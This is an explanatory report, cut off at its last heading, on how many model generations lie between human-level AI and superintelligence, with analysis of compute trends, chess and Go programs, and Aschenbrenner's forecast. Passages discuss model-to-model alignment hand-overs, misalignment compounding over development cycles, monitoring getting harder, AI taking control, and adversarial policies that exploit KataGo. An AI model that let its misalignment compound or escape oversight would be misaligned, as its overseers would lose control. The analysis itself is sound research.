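# How Many Model Generations Separate Human-Level AI from Superintelligence

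## What is being counted: human level, superintelligence and a generation

Here, human-level AI means AI that matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at those tasks. Neither exists yet by these definitions, and people who expect both tend to expect AI to do much of the building in between. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam describes the theory that each generation of AI builds a better successor, and does so sooner than the generation before, though he doubts the faster versions of this theory. The generations to be counted are the models between human-level AI and superintelligence, each more capable than the one that helped to build it.

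The number of generations matters for a safety proposal called bootstrapping, in which each model checks and aligns the next because people may not be able to check a system much more capable than themselves. Aligning a model means giving it the aims and limits its developers intend. OpenAI suggests a version of bootstrapping in the September 2026 edition of *Research acceleration*, where it writes that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. It also admits that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to aligned, full self-improvement, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

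Such a plan can fail at any hand-over from one model to the next, because an overseer with a small fault may miss the same fault, or a worse one, in its successor. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) expects the work of fully automated AI researchers to become more misaligned over successive development cycles. If he is right, a plan with thirty hand-overs is much riskier than one with three, even before anyone calculates the odds that every hand-over succeeds.

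### Effective compute, and a division

Counting generations requires a unit for measuring the distance between models. Many forecasters use effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 units of computation, and a year later trains a successor on 400 units with algorithms that are three times as efficient. The old algorithms would have needed 1,200 units to match the successor, so effective compute has grown twelvefold.

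Those made-up figures are close to the real trend. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) multiply three yearly growth rates: 1.5 for the computation a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. They also cite a newer estimate of 6 for algorithmic efficiency, which would raise the product to 22.5. They warn that the uncertainties compound along with the growth, so "tenfold a year" is a cautious round number.

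Because these factors multiply, it is easier to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, which add. Six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million. The relation behind every estimate of the chain's length is then a division:

$$\text{number of generations} = \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{step size}}$$

Here, distance is the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, and step size is the part of that gap that one generation covers. A gap of six orders of magnitude takes three generations if each covers two orders, or six if each covers one. Any remainder requires a whole extra generation, so a gap of five orders at two per generation also takes three.

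The calculation of how many generations are needed does not include time. At tenfold a year, six orders of magnitude take six years, whether the developer spreads them over three models or six. If AI researchers made the same progress in one year, the number of generations would stay the same unless the developer also changed how much progress went into each model. Forecasts of a fast takeoff and forecasts of few generations are therefore separate claims, though people often confuse them.

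Simple division also assumes equal steps. If the steps vary, their sum may never cover the distance. For example, steps of 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, each half the last, approach a total of four and never reach six. Another problem is that effective compute measures the inputs to a model, whereas "superintelligence" describes its abilities. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute yields linear growth in ability, exponential growth or something between. Any estimate of the distance in orders of magnitude therefore depends on a judgement about how much ability each one adds.

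### End points that move

The numerator depends on what the two words mean, and the people who use them disagree by a wide margin.

The most exact definitions come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a series of milestones, two of which matter here. The lower is top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and is therefore human-level AI as defined above. In practice, the group asks whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The higher is artificial superintelligence (ASI), whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

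"Twice the lead" sounds loose, but the group's notes give it a procedure, spelled out for AI researchers and carried over to other work:

1. Find the percentile the AI would occupy among the relevant humans, imagining unlimited draws from whatever process produced them (the notes suggest parallel Earths).
2. Turn the percentile into standard deviations (SDs), the usual unit of spread in human ability, using the normal curve.
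3. Require the AI's lead over the best human, in SDs, to be double the best human's lead over the median.

In a field of two million people, the best person is about five SDs above the median, so the superintelligence must be at fifteen, ten SDs beyond the best human. On the normal curve, fewer than one person in 10^50 is that far out, which is why the procedure needs its parallel Earths. In a field of a thousand people, the best person is only about three SDs above the median, so the superintelligence must be at nine, and the distance shrinks from ten SDs to six. To keep the distance from depending on the size of the field, the AI Futures Project fixes the population in its general definition. It imagines that everyone who took the SAT, the American college-entrance test, had professional training in the task. This choice is a convention, and a different one would give a different distance.

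Genewein and colleagues define both human level and superintelligence differently. Their AGI (artificial general intelligence) performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, well below the AI Futures Project's top expert. Their superintelligence must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years, with only 2010 technology so that they cannot win by building a superintelligence first. The AI must reliably beat that group in a tenth of the time or less, which means matching more than a hundred thousand person-years of expert work in a year.

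They also allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies running at once. A developer could then cover part of the distance to superintelligence by running more copies of a model it already has, without adding a generation to the count. A definition that compares the AI with one human at a time gives less weight to the number of copies.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses "superintelligence" for something much closer to human level. In the subtitle of his November 2026 essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he writes that he now expects superintelligence by 2030. In the text, he describes what he expects by then as AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

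The AI Futures Project would call a system that exactly meets that description, and does no better, a TED-AI, and it starts counting there. Genewein and colleagues grant that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they place it between their AGI and their ASI. For Patel, the count ends with this system. His forecast may well be right, but it can't be used to estimate how many generations follow human-level AI, because as he uses the terms that number is zero.

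Looser definitions are common. Mowshowitz, in the post on timelines, applies "superintelligence" to a system that can fully automate AI research, whatever it can do elsewhere. The economist Noah Smith went further in March 2026, arguing in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* that machines which combine a computer's memory and speed with most human cognitive skills already qualify, despite their gaps. He is concerned with whether AI could take control of the planet, and he points out that it need not be better at everything to do so, since humans took over from animals even though chimpanzees kept the better working memory. That is a fair point about danger, but if superintelligence has already arrived, there are no generations left to count.

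### A blurred starting line

Smith's gaps also complicate the definition of human level. AI ability is "jagged", far above human ability at some tasks and below it at others that look no harder.

Mathematics shows the high side. Patel reports that an AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. The problem had defeated specialists for decades. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. The low side shows in the tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to AI agents that same year. The company estimated how long each task would have taken a person and used an automated classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Over the six months before its September report, more than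 half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

Later figures show improvement, but on a different measure. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the share of tasks that agents complete on their own. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, that share rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. It also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Some of the rise may not reflect better agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers had also changed which tasks they chose to delegate.

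Naam argues that the same data contradict the forecasters. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) calculates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the AI's favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. On the benchmark from METR, an independent evaluation organisation, the corresponding figure had reached four hours early in 2026. Naam explains the gap by saying that benchmarks need tasks a machine can grade, which favours tidy ones. That seems right but incomplete. An 80% success rate is a strict bar, and OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided.

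Patel draws nearly the opposite lesson. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions in mathematics, and replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. He argues that AI research rewards well-scoped grinding more than mathematics does, because laboratories want recipes that work and don't need the theory.

The number of generations between human-level AI and superintelligence depends on which abilities define human level. If human-level AI must match experts at virtually everything, it arrives only when its slowest skill catches up, and by then its other skills will be far ahead. Genewein and colleagues make this point about their lower threshold: the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks. Such a system would have covered some of the distance to superintelligence by the time it reached human level. But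 a model needs only the skills of AI research to take over building its successor. The chain of overseers could therefore start with a model that is not yet human-level overall, and the links before that level would need to hold as well.

### Three meanings of "generation"

A generation is generally a newly trained model that replaces its predecessor as a developer's most capable system, but people apply the word in three ways.

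A model generation can mean a numbered flagship, as when GPT-6 follows GPT-5, or any new release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, which makes one generation by flagships and two by releases. A generation can also mean a fixed gain in effective compute, such as a hundredfold increase, regardless of product names or release dates.

If the gap is again six orders of magnitude and effective compute grows tenfold a year, closing it takes six years. That is three generations if a generation is a hundredfold gain, six if it is a developer's annual flagship, and 36 if it is any release and the developer releases something every two months. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI progress and still report counts of three and 36.

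None of these meanings is obviously the right one for someone worried about hand-overs. The Infobae report suggests that a model's part in making its successor can change even between point releases. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's researchers on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they considered central, and said that models had helped to carry the ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. The researchers who worked on later training stages and on safety monitoring still credited people alone. Counting only flagship models would miss this change in pretraining, which matters if the worry is influence passing from one model to the next.

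A count of public releases can also miss steps. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's reminder that AI companies hold unreleased models more powerful than those they sell. A company could build and replace several successive models internally before the public saw one.

Defining a generation as a fixed gain in effective compute avoids both problems because it ignores names and release dates, so this definition is best for calculation. However, no developer trains models on such a schedule, so a step in the calculation may not match any actual hand-over between models. The rest of this report specifies whether each use of "generation" means a flagship, a release or a fixed gain in effective compute.

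## Chess and Go programs that passed the best humans

Human level is much easier to define in board games than for AI in general, because ratings show who is stronger. Machines have also crossed the whole human range in chess and Go and kept improving. This makes it possible to count the programs between the first to match the human champion and the first that no human could expect to beat.

Both games use Elo ratings, which convert a difference in rating into an expected result. If the stronger player leads by $d$ points, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

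$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 gives 76% and 400 gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a lead of 1,200 means odds of a thousand to one. A rating only has meaning within the pool of players whose games produced it, which matters when the pool consists mostly of programs.

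### AlphaGo's four versions

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and whoever controls more of it at the end wins. DeepMind's program AlphaGo searched ahead, choosing which lines to follow by using one neural network to propose promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. The first published version learned from expert human games and then improved by playing itself. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. Its successor, which had larger networks and more training, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

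The third version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in late 2016 and early 2017, then beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017. AlphaGo Zero followed in October. It started from random play, with only the rules and no human games. After three days of training it won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol, and a larger network with 40 days of training beat Master 89–11.

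*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) rates all four versions of AlphaGo on one scale. *truth from zero* (2017), a post on a computer-science blog, puts AlphaGo Zero over 1,500 points above the best human players. If that means between 1,500 and 1,600, the best human was rated roughly 3,585 to 3,685, and subtracting that from the other versions' ratings gives their gaps.

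| Version | Result | Chips used in play | Elo | Gap to the best human | Expected score against the best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | 440–540 behind | 4–7% |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 50–150 ahead | 58–71% |
| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 against professionals, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 1,170–1,270 ahead | 99.9% |
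| AlphaGo Zero | 89–11 against Master, October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 1,500–1,600 ahead | over 99.9% |

(GPUs are graphics chips, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.)

The large rating gaps come mostly from games between programs, which tend to exaggerate differences. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because the ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. Master's 60–0 record against humans is a separate check, but it alone supports a lead of only about 500 points, because a human with a 5% chance of winning each game would lose 60 in a row about one time in twenty.

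The programs also grew stronger on less hardware. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credit better chips at first and better algorithms later.

Today's strongest open-source program, KataGo, learned by self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues estimate that training one of its networks took nearly 57 million games and would have kept a single Nvidia V100 data-centre chip busy for at least 15,881 days. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues rate networks of this kind at about 5,000 on the scale used for human professionals, compared with 3,877 for the best human ever. That lead of about 1,100 points implies odds of more than 600 to one that the network would win a game.

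A match in July 2026 measured the gap by giving Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, a two-stone handicap against KataGo, a head start worth about 18 points of territory. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, reports that Shin chose two stones because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", while three would have favoured him. He lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points (Korea JoongAng Daily, *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*) and the third by 11.5 (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Afterwards he still would not claim that he could consistently beat KataGo with two stones.

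Odds of 600 to one and a head start of 18 points may describe the same gap, but they give very different impressions of its size. The handicap also fits awkwardly with DeepMind's claim that Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which was about level with the best humans. Perhaps games between programs inflate handicaps as they inflate ratings, or perhaps humans have improved too. The commentator Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times that without ten years of training with AI, even a three-stone game would have been difficult for a human. If superintelligence is defined as a lead over the best humans, its threshold also changes as humans improve.

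### Chess and the width of the human range

Chess engines took much longer to cross the human range. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, dates beginner-level play (about 800 Elo) to 1957. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the leading engine of 1984 a rating of 1,631, slightly above the average player. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match does not establish a higher rating. By AI Impacts' account, engines passed the best humans in 2006, when the engine Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 and Kasparov, the highest-rated human, was at 2,851. On these figures, engines took 49 years to go from beginner to champion, and 22 years to go from ordinary amateur to champion.

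Chess engines kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the best humans. The best engine's rating rose roughly 2,100 points between 1957 and 2006, or 43 a year, and another 656 by July 2020, or 47 a year. The earlier rate is rough because AI Impacts could not find good sources for the earliest ratings. The best engine was then rated 3,558, which was 676 points above the highest rating any human had achieved, Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. That gap corresponds to an expected score of 98% for the engine.

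*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30% to 50% of the more recent progress to faster hardware and the rest to better software. It reports matches between old and new versions of Stockfish, a leading engine, with different amounts of thinking time. Computing power added 189 points, and its share depends on which of two estimates of the total gain is used. The paper cautions that the result may hold only for fast games.

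AI took different lengths of time to cross the human performance range in other tasks. In Go, it took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, ending in 2017 (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). Draughts took about 38 years, ending in 1994 (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020). In the video game StarCraft, AI took about 21 years and reached only a high professional level (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020). Image classifiers took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs (AI Impacts, 2020).

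The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the range of human ability is narrow, so very few generations would separate human-level AI from superintelligence. These dates show that programs took many years to cross that range. But years are a poor guide to the number of generations, because the effort put into the programs was so uneven. Go programs spent three decades below the best professionals, and then DeepMind's programs went from about 500 points behind the best human to more than 1,100 ahead in fifteen months.

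### How many versions came between

Counting the generations from human level to "no human can win" requires a cut-off for the latter. Suppose it is a lead of 600 Elo points, at which the best human would expect to score about three points in a hundred games. Go programs then crossed the gap in one named version, since AlphaGo Lee was about as good as the champion and its successor, Master, was past the cut-off.

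A straight line between the best chess engine's 2006 and 2020 ratings reaches 600 points above Carlsen's record rating in about 2018. If each year's best engine counts as a generation, that is twelve generations after 2006.

The size of a step depends partly on how much a developer puts into one version. When Silver and colleagues tested the changes in network design separately, switching to a newer design called a residual network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. Master had both changes, and their combined gain roughly matches its 1,119-point lead over AlphaGo Lee. If DeepMind had introduced the changes in separate versions, the first would probably have passed the 600-point cut-off, but reaching Master's level would have taken two versions instead of one.

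The count can also use fixed gains in effective compute. AlphaGo Zero allows a rough calculation because its two training runs used the same algorithm:

1. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games and passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, so after about 2.45 million games if the rate was steady.
2. The 40-day run produced 29 million games with a network twice as deep, which costs about twice as much to run. In units of the smaller network, that is about 58 million games.
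3. The ratio is about 24, or 1.4 orders of magnitude.

This probably overstates the distance, since the 40-day program finished well above Master and a larger network needs more computation to reach any given early level. The distance is still one generation if a generation is a hundredfold gain, and two if it is tenfold. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt converts Zero's training curve into human standard deviations, though he warns that comparing points within one run can make progress look too fast.

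The count grows again if it includes models that never left the laboratory. While training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind saved a new copy of the network every 1,000 training steps and tested it in 400 games against the best copy so far. If the new copy won more than 55%, it replaced the best copy and generated the games used to train later copies. Each replacement was a small generation. A 55% score is worth 35 Elo points, so the 1,119-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master corresponds to about 32 replacements if each copy barely qualified. There may have been more, because a copy's gain against its predecessor tends to be smaller against other opponents.

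The same gain in ability can therefore be counted as one named version, one or two fixed increases in computation, or about thirty internal replacements. The last count would matter most for a safety plan that relies on each model to check the next. In Go, however, none of the replacements relied on the old network to judge the new one, because the rules of the game determined the winner.

### Which features of games carry over

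The rules of Go provide a training signal that stays correct at any level of play, because counting the board identifies the winner even when both players are programs far beyond human ability. The rules also let the search compute the exact position that results from each sequence of moves. Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* contrasts this with the messiness of most real-world problems.

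Some intellectual work can be scored much as games can. A computer can check a formal proof, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Games are a reasonable guide to how far AI can surpass people at such work, but a poor guide to how far it can surpass them at judging which research question matters or whether a new model has the aims its developers intended, because nobody has a scoring rule for either.

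Self-play was also fast. AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each move in training, so DeepMind could train a single version on 29 million games. An AI company cannot run 29 million large training experiments to find the best recipe, so games are a bad guide to how much one generation can improve. If experience takes more time and compute to gather, each generation probably covers less of the distance to superintelligence, and a count of one generation is then too low for AI in general.

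Search at play time carries over better to language models. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055, below AlphaGo Fan and far below the best humans. Search added 2,130 points, so Zero's superiority over people depended entirely on computation during the game. A developer could make a fixed network play better by giving it more time to search. Language models can likewise do better with more time to reason, without a new generation. But a Go program can look ahead with perfect accuracy, whereas a model planning a business or an experiment has to guess how the world will respond.

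Games may also have a ceiling that general ability lacks. In draughts, programs passed the best humans in 1994 and reached perfect play in 2007, after which no successor could do better except at exploiting weak opponents. AI Impacts knows of no such bound for chess, but any game with fixed rules has a best possible result from each position. A ceiling limits how far programs can improve beyond the human range, and so how many generations of improvement can follow. Science and engineering may have no ceiling near human ability, in which case superintelligence could be much further above human level than Master was. Returns may instead diminish soon after human level, and the record of games isn't enough to tell which.

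Games also give direct evidence that a program can be superhuman on average without being reliable. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained solely to exploit KataGo. It lures KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. It won 97% of its games against a 2022 KataGo network that was searching well beyond the level needed for superhuman play. Amateurs can easily learn to defend against this trick. A human expert can also use it to beat KataGo, so "no human can win" was not literally true of a program well past the 600-point cut-off.

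KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training from December 2022. Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker against later networks, and it still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. They also put a defender through nine rounds of attack and repair. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, beat the final defender 81% of the time at a lower level of search. Changing the type of network did not remove the flaw. They mainly suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against itself may never reach the positions that expose its weakness.

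## What past language-model generations delivered, and Aschenbrenner's extrapolation

Language models have no single rating like Elo, so measuring the steps between them requires both the computation used to train each model and the scores it achieved. Developers count training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication.

*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole version number. The estimates for the first three models below are Epoch's, as collected in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024). The GPT-4.5 figure comes from the blogger tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* and covers only pretraining.

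| Model | Year | Training computation (FLOP) | Compared with the model before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 4 × 10^21 | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 75 times |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 | 27 to 133 times |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | ten times GPT-4's pretraining | 10 times |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | probably less than GPT-4.5 | below 1 |

Up to GPT-4.5, OpenAI raised the version number by one for about every hundredfold increase in training computation, and by half for about every tenfold increase.

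The extra computation in GPT-4.5 also seems to have improved the model as much as expected. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Algorithms probably improved little in that time, so the differences between the models' scores come mostly from computation. tmychow used those differences to estimate how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the pretraining should be, and found that GPT-4.5 was at least that good. OpenAI may have hoped for a larger improvement. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from its rival Anthropic.

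GPT-5 broke the pattern. Transformer calculates that continuing the trend would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. Epoch AI attributes the break to a change in post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to use what it has learned. Until about September 2024, most developers used a hundred times more computation for pretraining than for post-training. Researchers then learned to scale up post-training so that models reasoned at length before answering. Epoch roughly estimates that this let a model match one with ten times as much pretraining. By that estimate, a developer that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million and $2 million.

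OpenAI could in principle have applied the new method to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and spare compute for experiments, and that competition pushed it to release something sooner.

The saving was probably temporary. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could scale post-training tenfold every four months. If post-training started at a hundredth of the pretraining budget, it would catch up in about eight months, and further scaling would then take as much computation as it used to. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to need much more computation than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

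For a time, though, developers improved their best models with almost no increase in computation. Most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training computation. Epoch estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took 3.4 × 10^25, although the second figure could be wrong by a factor of three either way. Counting generations by raw computation would therefore leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

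### What a generation gained in ability

Version numbers stopped tracking computation after GPT-4, so comparing later generations requires a measure of what the models can do. Individual benchmarks are poor for this because the leading models all approach full marks within one to three years. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's position on the scale into an expected score. The scale works much like Elo ratings. Only differences between positions are meaningful, and on any one benchmark, gaining a given number of points multiplies the odds of success by the same factor wherever the model starts.

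On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 125.8, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 24 points in 29 months, and the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was 17 points in 13 months. The second gain was about 30% smaller but took less than half as long.

Even three points can make a visible difference. Epoch AI places two small versions of GPT-5 at 138.8 and 142.0. The weaker one solved 8% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, and the stronger one solved 19%. Naam also cites Epoch's rule of thumb that the length of task a model can complete on METR's benchmark roughly doubles with every five points. By that rule, GPT-5 could complete tasks nearly thirty times as long as GPT-4 could, and GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks about ten times as long as GPT-5.

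Earlier steps are harder to compare with these. Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found dramatic improvement both times. But it measured each step on the benchmarks prominent at the time, so the comparison cannot show that the two steps were equal.

OpenAI also released many models between the numbered ones. Its main models after GPT-4 include GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. These eleven steps average under four points each. Rival companies' models also held the record at times, and including them raises the count past twenty, at about two points each. The 41 points therefore span two generations by version number, eleven by OpenAI's main models and more than twenty by releases across the industry.

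Releases have become more frequent since. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report, counts 44 models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November. Twelve came in the last six weeks of that period, or one every three and a half days. OpenAI released 14 of the 44 and Anthropic 12.

Most of these releases did not replace their developer's best model, so they do not count as generations. OpenAI describes GPT-6.1 Sol, released in late September, as close to Astra's intelligence at a fifth of the price. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on the same day, are one underlying model with different safeguards. Perhaps six of OpenAI's 14 releases took over as its most capable model, but that is still six in under a year, during which the version number rose by one.

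Some of these steps between point releases were large. In Anthropic's own tests, its new top model, Fable 5.2, scored 69.9% on a software-engineering benchmark, up from 62.3% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 also overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

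Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In it he estimates the distance from human level to superintelligence by comparing it with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

Aschenbrenner first counts the orders of magnitude of growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Raw compute grew 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 orders. Algorithms had been improving by about half an order a year, both in image recognition, where the data covered nine years, and in language models, where there was less evidence. He credits algorithms with only one to two orders because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022. The total is 4.5 to 6 orders of effective compute.

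He describes the gains by comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student.

He then projected the same trends forward and expected another three to six orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about five. He argued that a second jump of this size would probably produce models that outperform PhDs and the best experts in a field. He calls this AGI, by which he means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. That is a narrower test than matching experts at virtually everything, though he expects such systems to do nearly any job that people can do remotely.

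*II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, the next chapter, asks how many of these systems a company could run. Aschenbrenner assumes tens of millions of chips at about a dollar an hour each. At 2024 prices, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so the chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He supposes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. The number of human equivalents is then

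$$\frac{10^{12}}{6{,}000} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{8}$$

Aschenbrenner rounds this to 200 million and halves it to leave chips free for experiments. A leading company had a few hundred researchers working on algorithms, so its research effort would rise by a factor of several hundred thousand, which he rounds to a million.

Aschenbrenner assumes that automated AI researchers would speed up progress tenfold, from half an order of magnitude a year to five. He does not claim a millionfold speed-up, because the researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. He argues that a tenfold speed-up is plausible because they could test ideas on small models, avoid bugs and choose experiments better. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding errors and running only the most informative experiments could cut the computation needed for most projects by a factor of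 three to ten.

The best objection he reports is from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the leading companies, which suggests that researchers without chips do not help much. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics were working on other problems and did not know the companies' methods. That partly explains why they contributed so little, but the tenfold figure is still a judgement about how efficiently future systems could use chips, since nobody had such systems to test.

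If the figure is right, a year of automated research adds about as much effective compute as separated GPT-2 from GPT-4. Aschenbrenner infers that the resulting AI would be as far above the best AI researchers as a smart high-school student is above a preschooler, which he calls superintelligence. He thought this could happen within a year of AGI, but he also described a slower path in which the last human bottlenecks delay the tenfold pace until 2028 or 2029.

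### Five orders of magnitude as generations

GPT-4 came two version numbers after GPT-2, so Aschenbrenner's argument implies that superintelligence is two numbered generations beyond human level. Other ways of counting the same five orders of magnitude give different numbers of generations.

| What counts as one generation | Generations in the jump |
|---|---|
| A large training run, as Aschenbrenner expects them | one or two |
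| A whole GPT version number (2.25 to 3 orders of effective compute) | two |
| A hundredfold gain in effective compute | three |
| A tenfold gain in effective compute | five |
| Any record-setting release, at the rate from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra | more than twenty |

The first row differs from the second because a large training run takes months. A company that was finding new algorithms every week would not want to start a new run for each improvement. Aschenbrenner expects it to collect several orders of magnitude of gains from small experiments and then put them all into "one or a couple of big runs". This worries him because each new model would be much more capable than the last.

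But he also mentions that a company could train more often by using one of its five orders of magnitude to finish a run in days instead of months. It could then train many intermediate models within the year, though the final model would be somewhat less capable. The physical limits on training therefore permit either one enormous step or a long series of smaller ones.

Aschenbrenner is also less definite about the distance than the comparison with GPT-4 suggests. Near the start of the chapter he writes that developers will "turn the crank one more time—or two or three more times" after AGI. That means one to three numbered generations if each turn is one version number, or two to six if each is a jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

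In the same passage, he also suggests that superintelligence might exceed ordinary adults by as much as they exceed an elementary-school pupil, which widens the range again. On his scale, GPT-3 is the pupil. GPT-4, the high-school student, is 2.5 to 4 orders of magnitude above it, and the top expert is about five orders above GPT-4. An ordinary adult falls between the student and the expert, so the distance from pupil to adult is anywhere from 2.5 to 9 orders. At about 2.5 orders per version number, that is one to four numbered generations. Five orders is within this range, but the range is too wide for a comparison with schoolchildren to fix the distance precisely.

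### Whether equal compute brings equal ability

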